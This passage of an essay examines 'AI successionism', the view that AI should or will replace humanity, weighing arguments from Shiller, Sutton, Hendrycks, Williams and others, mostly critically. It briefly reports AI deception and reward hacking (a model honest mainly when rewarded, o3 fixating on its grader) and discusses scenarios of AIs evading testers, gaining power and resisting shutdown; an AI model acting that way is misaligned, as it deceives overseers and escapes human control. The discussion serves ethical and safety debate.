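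His hesitation over whether humanity should survive may mean that he doesn't care much whether it does. Or he may have been wondering what "the human race" would include, since he went straight on to say that he wanted technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. If he hopes for immortal beings who used to be people, he may not have known whether keeping "the human race" would allow for them.

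Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes the whole exchange, including Thiel's yes, and objects mainly to what came after it. Torres compares Thiel's wish to transform humanity with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists. This criticism would be just as strong if Thiel had said yes without pausing. The interview is very weak evidence that Thiel welcomes replacement by machines.

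### Who predicts, who accepts, who urges?

The table classifies each person by the statements above, and some of them may believe more than they have said.

| Who | Attitude to succession | Would humans survive? | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Predicts it and, according to Torres, welcomes it | Perhaps some, as minds in machines | Phrases quoted by a critic |
| Page | Accepts it as desirable | Not stated | Someone else's recollection |
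| Sutton | Predicts it and urges people not to resist | Perhaps not | Partly his own interview, partly quoted by a critic |
| Faggella | Urges it, if the successor is worthy | Not a condition | A speech that a reporter heard |
| Verdon | Urges faster AI and has no preference for biology | Not stated | His own writing, quoted by a reporter |
| Davis | Accepts it and hopes that it has a point | Left open | Her own essay |
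| Musk | Predicts it and now seems to accept it | He says he wants them to | His own posts, with a disputed meaning |
| Thiel | Wants humans transformed | He says they should | His own interview, with a disputed meaning |

None of the eight says that killing people would be good. The more common view is that human survival isn't what matters most. That view is easier to hold without feeling like a bad person, but it would still alarm anyone who expected protection from someone who held it.

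### How common is the view?

Accounts of how common this view is rely on impressions, which conflict. Samuel writes that succession is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. But at the symposium she attended, Faggella told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". As an organiser, Faggella has reason to make his movement sound large, so his remark is some evidence that it is small. Shapiro, the former believer, describes its supporters as a growing but still small group.

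In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says her impression is that a large fraction of people who work on AI safety would endorse humanity's replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI, even over a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets. She gives no figures. Ruxandra Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco see control by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. However, she had lived there for three weeks, and people could accept handing control to an AI while hating the idea of human extinction.

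There seems to be no reliable count of successionists, among AI researchers or anyone else. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers don't provide one, because their best-known question is about how likely extinction is, not whether it would be bad. A few guests from three large companies at one symposium are not a representative sample of their thousands of colleagues.

Support among the general public is probably low. Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Those visions are meant to be good for humans, so a future without humans would presumably be less popular. Torres claims that approximately 8.3 billion people, everyone on Earth, oppose a takeover by superintelligence, but this figure is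 rhetoric rather than a measurement.

A rare view can still matter if the people who hold it build AI. Musk owns an AI company, and companies use Sutton's work on reinforcement learning in training their models. Knowing what a few hundred senior people at the leading laboratories think would therefore be more useful than another poll of the public.

The number of successionists also depends heavily on whom the label covers. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow. By Torres's account, many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but want posthumans to supplant our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

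Scott Alexander would be hard to classify under either definition. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he considers how his willingness to accept AIs as successors would depend on whether they were conscious, whether they were distinct individuals or something like a hive mind, and whether they cared about art, science and philosophy. If surveyed only on whether AI should replace humanity, he would probably answer no, which would leave out the conditions under which he might change his answer.

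## Is it a prejudice to want humans to continue?

Most successionists make their case in talks, posts and interviews, which leave little room for careful argument. The philosopher Derek Shiller gives a step-by-step argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He thinks that if artificial creatures could have much better lives than ours, we should let them replace us, and that our reluctance is a bias. His argument doesn't rely on evolution or on the claim that nobody could stop the machines.

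### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, which includes being conscious, falling in love and enjoying mathematics. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults, such as ageing, illness, cruelty to each other and wanting things we can't have. We have these faults because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy.

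Shiller then has to explain why we should do anything for creatures that don't exist. Most people believe it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. Yet doing so wouldn't make particular people worse off, because a different policy would change who has children and when, and the people living in the ruined climate would never have been born (the non-identity problem). If the policy is wrong anyway, that seems to be because it leads to worse lives than another policy would, whoever lives them. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should make future lives much *better* when we would sacrifice comparatively little.

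Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial creatures might get more happiness out of them than humans can. Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources.

Shiller proposes that each generation have fewer children, or have artificial ones instead. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Nobody would kill or force anyone, and Shiller wouldn't stop anyone from having a baby. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but not that it would be wrong to carry on as we are.

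He answers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that designers could build in the best amount, which is unlikely to be the amount humans happen to have. Another is that medicine could perfect humans, to which he replies that we would still need a lot of food and space. A third is that a world without us would be less varied. He replies that machines could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain for diversity's sake.

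### Ten billion humans or a hundred billion machines

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose eight billion people are alive, and each will have a life worth 50 points if humanity carries on. After them, the Earth can support either ten billion more humans whose lives are worth 50 points each or 100 billion machines whose lives are worth 80 each. If the people alive now agree to be the last, each loses 5 points, perhaps because they won't have the grandchildren they wanted. Alternatively, the machines kill everyone halfway through life, which frees enough resources for another ten billion machines.

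| Outcome | People alive now | Those who come later | Total, in billions of points | Average | Total for people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 8 billion at 50 | 10 billion humans at 50 | 900 | 50 | 400 |
| Gradual replacement | 8 billion at 45 | 100 billion machines at 80 | 8,360 | 77 | 360 |
| Violent replacement | 8 billion at 25 | 110 billion machines at 80 | 9,000 | 76 | 200 |

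On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall, so gradual replacement is more than nine times as good as humans continuing. Average well-being is also higher with replacement, and Shiller doesn't say whether he thinks we should count the total or the average. But on a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. If we count only the people alive now, the best outcome is for humans to continue.

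The bottom row should worry anyone who holds the total view, because mass murder ranks highest. Shiller rules this out, since his principle applies only when we would sacrifice little. But a person who cares only about the total has no reason to accept that limit, so successionists who talk about vast amounts of future happiness need to explain what would stop them from using violence to get it.

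Another well-known difficulty with the total view is that ten trillion machines with lives worth a single point each would outscore every row in the table. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this sort of result the "repugnant conclusion". Shiller's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because he asks for better lives as well as more of them.

The person-affecting view protects people who are alive but may not protect humanity. If AI cured diseases and kept the last generation company, raising the value of their lives from 45 points to 55, gradual replacement would be better on that view too.

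Much of the gap between the rows comes from scarcity. In the example, one human uses the resources of ten machines, so keeping ten million people would mean giving up 100 million machines, or 0.1% of the total. Even a slight preference for having some humans around would outweigh that loss. If the machines could also settle other planets, they would have little need of this one. A reader of Nina Panickssery's essay *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that people with ordinary hopes for their friends and families should get everything within a billion light years, and abstract maximisers should get the rest. Another reader replies that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about on a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

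### Dying out and being gone

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may disagree about why. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone thinks going extinct violently would be dreadful. Torres sorts views by what they imply about being extinct.

On an *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. An AI that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have as many victims. But if an AI used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

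On a *further-loss view*, extinction is also bad because it prevents everything that would have come later. Parfit thought the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Others mourn the loss of art, unfinished science, or the only creatures known to act for moral reasons. On such views even a painless, voluntary ending can be appalling, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

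A *pro-extinctionist view* holds that it would be better if humanity did not exist, because human suffering or the damage we do to nature would end. Most people who hold this view still think it is wrong to kill anyone. Torres also uses the term as an accusation against a movement.

Like Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a further-loss view can support succession as well as extinction warnings, provided that machines live the future lives that humans lose. This can be easy to miss when "human" is defined broadly. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use the word for our species and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". By that definition, Shiller's replacement of humans by machines wouldn't count as human extinction. Equivalence theorists have a firmer objection to killing people for the sake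 of the distant future, though they may sound less alarmed about that future.

Torres also describes a kind of suffering that only extinction would cause, because people could no longer comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would lose interest in much of what we value if we knew that nobody would come after us. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher starts from a similar idea but draws a hopeful conclusion, that human-like machines could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", in which lives like ours continue after we die. That would reduce the five-point loss in the example, provided people came to see the machines as their own.

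### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the successionists for Vox, rejects the idea of ranking humans and machines from no particular point of view. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that "we're valuable to us". She doesn't want to keep humanity exactly as it is. Farming changed the shape of human jaws long before anyone thought of brain chips, and she thinks a humanism that relies on fixed human traits is a poor guide to the future.

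The British philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar case in *The Human Prejudice*, a late essay that never mentions AI. Williams thought that people who feel humanity is insignificant confuse the idea that we have failed a test of cosmic importance with the idea that no such test exists. If there is no cosmic point of view, we can't be unimportant from it. Our lives matter from our own point of view. On this account, when Daniel Faggella urges people to forget their chromosomes and ask "cosmic questions", he is appealing to a point of view that doesn't exist.

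A successionist can answer that a happy machine's life would be valuable to the machine, as a happy person's life is to that person, and Shiller's argument requires no more than that. But this gives machines a claim only once they exist, because a machine that nobody builds doesn't miss out on a life.

Our great-grandchildren don't exist yet either, and the same reasoning applies to them. Samuel's principle explains why nobody may sweep living people aside, but it doesn't directly explain why there should be any humans in 2300. For that, she has to appeal to what people alive today care about.

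Many people care a great deal about having descendants. This is a serious problem for Shiller, because his principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little by being replaced. He treats attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own race, and asks readers to set it aside. But losing something you love is painful even if your attachment to it is a bias. If most people would experience the end of humanity as the loss of much of what they live for, that loss isn't small.

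### Is loyalty to humans like racism?

The word "speciesism" is meant to recall racism and sexism, but Williams denies that it works the same way. Racists who had to defend themselves rarely gave "he's black" as their whole reason. They added false claims about intelligence or character. But if you hear that there are human beings in a burning building, you send help without asking what they can do. Their being human is reason enough, and it doesn't depend on a false theory.

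The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu calls this difference an accident of history, because a racist who preferred his own race without offering any theory would still be a racist. Grau (2016) replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, not how they must work. Savulescu seems right that the absence of a bad excuse doesn't make a preference acceptable, and Williams admits that the difference doesn't prove his case.

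Williams has a better argument, which starts from what would replace the preference for humans. The philosopher Peter Singer says that killing a person is so serious because of qualities such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should check each individual for them. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia may then fail the test. Williams asks why these qualities should matter when being human doesn't. If they matter because we care about them, being human can matter for the same reason. If they are simply better, regardless of anyone's point of view, the argument again depends on a cosmic judge.

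Savulescu objects that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and that this requires no cosmic judge. Grau answers that if such objective reasons exist, there could equally be an objective reason for humans to care about humanity. Neither has shown that the other is confused. But if concern for happiness can be a starting point without further proof, it is hard to see why loyalty to humanity can't.

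People can still use loyalty to excuse terrible behaviour, so what they do out of loyalty matters. Racism was monstrous mainly because it denied people who already existed work, votes and freedom. If we decline to build a machine, there is no machine to mistreat. If conscious AIs existed and we enslaved them because they weren't human, the comparison with racism would be much closer.

Williams's defence was mostly about animals, and he placed weight on the fact that no animal can argue back. An AI can argue back, but Williams also considered creatures that could, imagining kindly aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. To keep the peace, they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects some humans to collaborate and others to resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He argues that the resisters would be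 appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use all the time without having to name it.

Grau quotes Singer as replying that we should reject tribal instincts and take the side that "does what is right", although Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove us. Savulescu accepted that people could resist out of self-interest, but wrote that we might have reason to create "such vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Grau suspects that no argument will ever get the two camps to agree.

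Savulescu also imagines that half the people we know turn out to have bodies made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't matter. Grau replies that the example shows only that the biological definition of "human" doesn't matter, because we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense. That is a good answer, but it helps the successionists a little, because if someone with a silicon body can be human in the everyday sense, an AI that had lived among people and shared their lives might one day count as human in that sense too.

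Panickssery gives a more personal version of the argument from loyalty. She admits it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for "smarter, kinder, happier people".

She would accept very slow change in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when our ape ancestors gradually became human. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which apes farm llamas for meat, but the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes, and take over the planet. Even if the llamas were better company, the apes would not regard them as their descendants.

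One of her readers objects that an instinct isn't a justification, since evolution also gave him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. Another replies that the wish to hurt people interferes with our other aims, while we can keep a preference for our own kind without giving up much else. The first reader doubts this, because a world filled with humans might leave no room for other happy minds. Both are partly right, because a preference for one's own kind is a reason to keep a place for humans but a much weaker reason to fill the galaxy with them.

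### What if nobody is there?

Shiller acknowledges that his argument depends on the machines being conscious. If they had no experiences, 100 billion of them would add nothing to the total. He thinks it is "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he points out that this doubt doesn't answer the moral question, because someone who relies on it would have to concede if science showed that the machines were conscious.

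He also offers a reason to expect machine consciousness. We believe that animals have experiences because their behavior and internal processes are somewhat like ours, and artificial minds might meet the same test. Current chatbots are a difficult case. They learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so their talk is weaker evidence of experience than a dog's yelp. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. Although that possibility is a good reason to treat machines with care, it is a poor reason to let them replace humans.

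On the total view, however, even a small chance that the machines are conscious can be enough to justify replacing humanity. In the example, gradual replacement is worth 360 billion points plus 8,000 billion times the chance that the machines are conscious, while carrying on is worth 900 billion. Replacement therefore has the higher expected total if that chance is above 7 percent. At 10 percent, the total view favours replacement even though there is a 90 percent chance that nobody would ever feel anything again.

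Hardly anyone would take that bet, and if it failed, nobody would be left to find out. Someone who holds the total view can also refuse it, because waiting a century to learn more about consciousness would lose little if the benefits lasted for millions of years.

### Better minds and better morals

Samuel reports that successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors, and that even aligning them with human values would therefore be wrong. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone won't make AIs morally better than us.

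Shiller can reply that his machines would be caring, loyal and wise because their makers would choose to make them so, not because they were intelligent. But his second assumption looks weakest here, because the people who train AI today can't reliably choose its character. OpenAI unintentionally built a model that kept its promises mainly when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Training might also produce machines that were conscious and miserable. If half of the 100 billion had lives worth 80 points and half had lives worth minus 80, the total would be zero, and replacement would be far worse than carrying on.

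Shiller's argument requires the machines to be happy, but not to be good. Vicious machines would probably make one another unhappy, but a contented tyrant would still add to the total happiness. Many successionists say they want successors with better morals than ours, but Shiller's argument doesn't ensure that the machines would have them.

### Dignity without a test

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as ideas behind the promises of AI. According to Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo teaches that God created human beings in his image, which gives them a dignity that doesn't depend on their usefulness or abilities. LaPresse's *Risk of new forms of dehumanisation, we must urgently remain human* (2026) quotes him on a humanity "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour".

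If our dignity never depended on being the cleverest creatures, we can't lose it when something cleverer arrives. Leo also worries about what ranking does to people. Rome Reports' *These are the key points of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* says he traces the danger to a technocratic mindset that risks treating some people as more valuable than others. For example, Grau quotes Savulescu as writing that, on a version of Savulescu's own approach, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Anyone who says that machines should replace us because they are more capable will find it hard to explain why more capable people shouldn't also take priority over less capable ones.

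Shiller could accept that everyone alive has equal dignity, since he compares lives that might exist and doesn't rank those that already do. Equal dignity forbids killing the last generation, but it doesn't obviously require them to have children. Leo's reason for saying that no machine could have such dignity is religious. Williams thought that the special importance Christianity gave to humans was an illusion the modern world had outgrown, so he and Leo would each reject the other's grounds for defending humanity. A reader who doesn't share Leo's faith can still accept the narrower point that basic rights shouldn't depend on scoring well on some measure.

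### Successors on conditions

Scott Alexander looks for a position between Larry Page's and Elon Musk's. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he imagines two futures. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, put up monuments to great robots and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere in between, and says he could see it as a catastrophe or as basically fine, depending on the details.

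He doesn't assume that successors would meet his conditions of consciousness, individuality and an interest in art and ideas. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AIs have nothing like them. A machine that pursued a single goal would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no use for music.

Alexander also doesn't expect people to avoid the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program on its own, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks combinations of human and AI would have a similarly brief advantage over AI alone, which would probably end before surgeons learned how to make them.

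Even if the successors met all these conditions, he would still be uneasy. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. They are conscious individuals with their own hopes, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back, and he doesn't think that makes us speciesists, any more than Native Americans were racists for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Living people have rights to life, liberty and property. If the aliens want to kill us, he adds, "they're not as superior to us as they think".

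Alexander would therefore be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force. This condition protects people more than the others do, because it limits what even a perfect successor may do and excludes the bottom row of the table whatever the total. It is also the easiest to check, since people would know if machines were attacking them but might never know whether the machines were conscious. He thinks acceptable successors won't appear by default, and that making them would take the same work as making an AI we could trust with decisions about our fate. On that point, he is asking successionists to do what people who warn of extinction already want.

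His ban on force still leaves a large gap, because humanity could disappear without violence. In his own optimistic story, humans may die out because they find robots more fun than real relationships. Nobody would have attacked them or violated their rights, and perhaps nobody would ever have decided that humanity should end.

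## Does evolution or inevitability justify stepping aside?

Shiller argues that machines could have better lives than ours. Richard Sutton's main argument for succession doesn't depend on that. He thinks machines will take over whether or not people want them to, which leaves only the question of how to feel about it. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, he set out four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
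2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he means succession by either AI or "augmented humans", people who have used technology to improve their own minds. Even if all four steps of his argument are right, our own descendants might still be in charge.

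The steps are all descriptions or predictions. None implies that succession would be good, and Sutton told Patel that some possible outcomes are bad. He makes a value judgement only afterwards, when he encourages people to "think positively". He describes, from what he calls the point of view of the universe, how dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing minds. He thinks we should be proud of this. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves directly from prediction to approval, calling AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

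Even if AI replacing humanity would be a stage in the universe's development, that gives nobody a reason to be proud of it or to hurry it along. The same is true of the stars burning out, which physicists expect to happen eventually.

### How inevitable is it?

Sutton's predictions about technology are easier to accept than his other claims. Shapiro, who no longer believes in succession, still expects machines to surpass us in nearly every ability that matters. Sutton may be wrong that researchers will understand intelligence, but he doesn't need that step, because companies already build capable AI without understanding it. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, and MIRI would probably accept most of them.

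The claim that greater intelligence brings power is less certain. The smartest people seldom run countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines gain power only where people give it to them. A superintelligence might be so far ahead of us that the comparison with smart people fails, but the outcome would still depend on whether anyone builds one.

The argument therefore depends most on the absence of a single decision-maker. There is none today, but people can sometimes stop a dangerous activity without a world government. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. AI is a harder case, because industry could find substitutes for those chemicals and no country could win a war by secretly making more of them. Coordination on AI may well fail, but it isn't certain to. If every company would prefer to slow down but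 none will go first, an agreement could change the situation.

Sutton doesn't want that kind of agreement. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in Singapore where he described many calls for safety as "really calls for centralised control" and urged people to resist them. He reasonably fears that central authorities would abuse their power, and he prefers decentralised cooperation. But a treaty between independent countries is a form of decentralised cooperation. Sutton can predict that humanity won't coordinate and can also hope that it doesn't, but people who follow his advice will help make his prediction come true.

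He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. The same objection applies to building a superintelligence, which would decide the future for people who never agreed to it.

Sutton's argument also has no dates. If the chance of an AI takeover were 10 percent in every decade, it would be 65 percent over a century and 99.5 percent over five centuries, which is close to inevitable. But if people got better at preventing a takeover, so that the chance halved each decade, the total would stay below 19 percent however long they waited. Anyone who calls succession inevitable is therefore predicting that people won't get much better at preventing it. Even a certain outcome can be worth delaying, just as a doctor should keep treating a patient even though everyone eventually dies.

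Shapiro doubts the prediction for a different reason. He argues that people want to survive, so nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. This is too optimistic, because investors already pay for AI that can do more and more human jobs, and they can do this without wanting it to replace humanity. Shapiro considers whether people might give up control through many small compromises, but says he isn't convinced. His better argument is that people could use superintelligence to become healthier and more capable while keeping the human form, and he sees no reason to think this less likely than leaving humanity behind.

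### What does evolution favour?

People have predicted that machines will overtake us since soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that we would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that many such predictions relied on an outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection. If it did, a more intelligent machine would be the natural next step, and an improvement.

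Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks some leading technologists still confuse evolution with progress. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he criticises Larry Page, Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has written that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" but that there is beauty in being a tiny part of a grander scheme. Hendrycks replies that natural selection favours whatever spreads, which sometimes includes cruelty, and he gives lions as an example. Males often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, and such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

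Hendrycks adds that unchecked evolution might also be bad for the machines. Animals have evolved claws, armour and poisons to compete with each other, often leaving neither side better off, and AIs could end up in similar conflicts. Even someone who cares only about filling the universe with intelligent life should therefore be careful. He estimates that going slowly would mean losing the chance to colonise at most a few galaxies a year, while a disaster could mean losing all of them.

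Hendrycks nevertheless agrees with the successionists that selection favours AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three, because developers make many models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

He then imagines how competition could shape them. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it usually gets better results, and other companies copy the rival. As months pass without an obvious mistake, managers stop checking the AI's work and let it control budgets and hire staff. The AIs that spread are those that gain influence and are hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish in the same sense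 that a liver fluke's is, without implying that the AI intends to be selfish.

Sutton and Hendrycks both expect competition to give AI more power, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sutton takes the lack of coordination as given. Hendrycks writes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could "thwart natural selection", and he recommends regulation, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and institutions that reward cooperation.

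In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent and asked why Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, where people choose which animals reproduce, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders got rid of aggressive dogs. The prediction of selfishness applies only to blind selection, where nobody chooses. So far, people decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire, so AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Boudry and Friederich don't claim this makes AI safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and some armies want lethal machines.

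A simple invented model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one AI in a hundred is selfish. Companies make 10 percent more copies of selfish AIs in each generation because these get better results, while testers find and remove some of them.

| Selfish AIs that testers remove in each generation | Selfish share after 50 generations | Selfish share after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 99% |
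| 5% | 8% | 45% |
| 20% | Almost none | Almost none |

Selfishness dies out above a threshold of about 9 percent, as it did in gentle dogs, but below that it spreads even though people control the breeding.

An AI that hides its selfishness could keep the removal rate below that line. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the trait came from. That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's evolutionary story, but ordinary training could produce selfishness. OpenAI's o3 became more focused on its grader within a single training run, without any competition between generations. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral" and copied itself without human supervision.

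Neither side's account of AI evolution supports the successionist case for stepping aside. If Boudry and Friederich are right that people are choosing which machines spread, then people would be responsible for succession. Hendrycks expects natural selection to determine which AIs succeed us, but he also expects it to favour selfish ones.

### Are AIs our children?

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who horrify us. But calling them offspring doesn't settle whether to give them control of the world. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

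Parents can usually accept that their children will take over because parents and children share many values and live alongside each other for decades, and because parents don't expect their children to kill them. No one forces other families to give up what they have in the process.

Shared values are a particular problem for Sutton's version of the comparison. Today's language models at least learn from human writing, but he considers them a dead end. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience. He illustrated this with a video of a baby exploring its toys. But a baby also inherits a human brain, with its capacity for affection, and spends years depending on people who can correct it.

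Sutton would reply that experience can teach good behaviour. In Singapore he said he wanted a world where AI sees cooperation as "the natural thing to do". That may work while AI needs people. Once it is much stronger, it may get little from cooperating with us, so its experience might teach it the opposite. He also told Patel that children's values often seem strange to their grandparents. This is true, but most of those children still think it is wrong to kill their grandparents. The paperclip machine in *Should The Future Be Human?* even destroys every record of human history to use the atoms.

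Human generations overlap long enough for power to pass gradually and for parents to notice when something has gone wrong. People alive today will overlap with the first advanced AIs and can try to teach them. But Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes. In that case, people would teach only the first generation, and later ones would learn from machines.

If AIs are humanity's children, nothing in Sutton's four steps protects the parents. Old people die, but their children don't usually kill them for their property. Sutton has compared an off switch for AI to a button that turns off a disobedient child. Most parents would refuse such a button, but they would still want the police to stop a grown-up child who attacked people.

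The comparison between AI and children is weakest on consent. A couple who have a child don't oblige their neighbours to leave it their property, but if a few companies produced an AI heir, everyone would lose their inheritance, including the human children who expected to grow up and take over. Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary and called this "a very important point". That is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that humanity has no way to make a decision together, since it would then have no way to agree to its replacement.

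People might one day live for generations with AIs that share their values, harm no one, and take on responsibilities only when people offer them. Such AIs would have a better claim to be our children because of how they had behaved, not just because we made them.

### Why might the idea spread?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) offers an explanation of why these arguments could be weak and still attract intelligent people. Kulveit treats ideas as memes, which spread from mind to mind much as genes spread through a population, and which may spread whether or not they are true.

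He begins with people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. This is uncomfortable because most people want to think of themselves as good. The builders may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side, and believe from experience that technology makes life better. Psychologists call such a conflict between beliefs cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes it is likely to catch on. Successionism removes all of it at once, because builders who accept it can see themselves as heroes on the winning side, working toward a good future.

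Such an idea can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it. People combine existing attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AIs as children, and claims to know where history is heading, and they repeat the versions that bring relief. Kulveit acknowledges that people building AI have more common ways to feel better, such as believing that the risk is low or that it is best for responsible people to build it first.

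The account doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can believe something true because it is comforting. Kulveit calls successionism "false and dangerous", but he sets its truth aside when explaining why it spreads. The same kind of explanation can also be used against people who warn of extinction. One reader of his post wondered whether a very high P(doom) might be comfortable, since someone who expects to fail anyway can't be blamed. Kulveit agreed that the spread of extinction fears was also a strange and interesting case.

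His explanation predicts that the pressure will be greatest among people closest to AI development and will grow as human-level AI approaches. A survey that found many successionists at AI companies would be some evidence for this, but not enough, because people who already admire machine minds may be more likely to take those jobs. Researchers would need to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, belief in succession should grow after people start the work, mainly among those who think it is dangerous, and fade in some of those who leave. Builders who think AI is harmless have no conflict to resolve, so their views should change less.

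Nobody seems to have done such a study, and individual cases give the account mixed support. Musk fits it well. He feared in 2014 that humans were only a bootloader, later founded an AI company, and by 2026 was describing that role as a possible success. The AI company employee who spoke to Teslo fits partly. He feared that everyone might die and said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence, which relieves him of some responsibility, but he didn't pretend to like the outcome he expected.

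Sutton fits Kulveit's explanation less well. He does build AI, and he left his previous company in 2026 to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. But he shows little sign of the fear that is supposed to cause the conflict, and told his audience in Singapore that superintelligent AI would be an "unalloyed good". Shiller argued for replacement as a philosopher and had no work building AI to excuse. Kulveit's explanation may be right about some successionists, but people also reach the view in other ways, including by reasoning about it.

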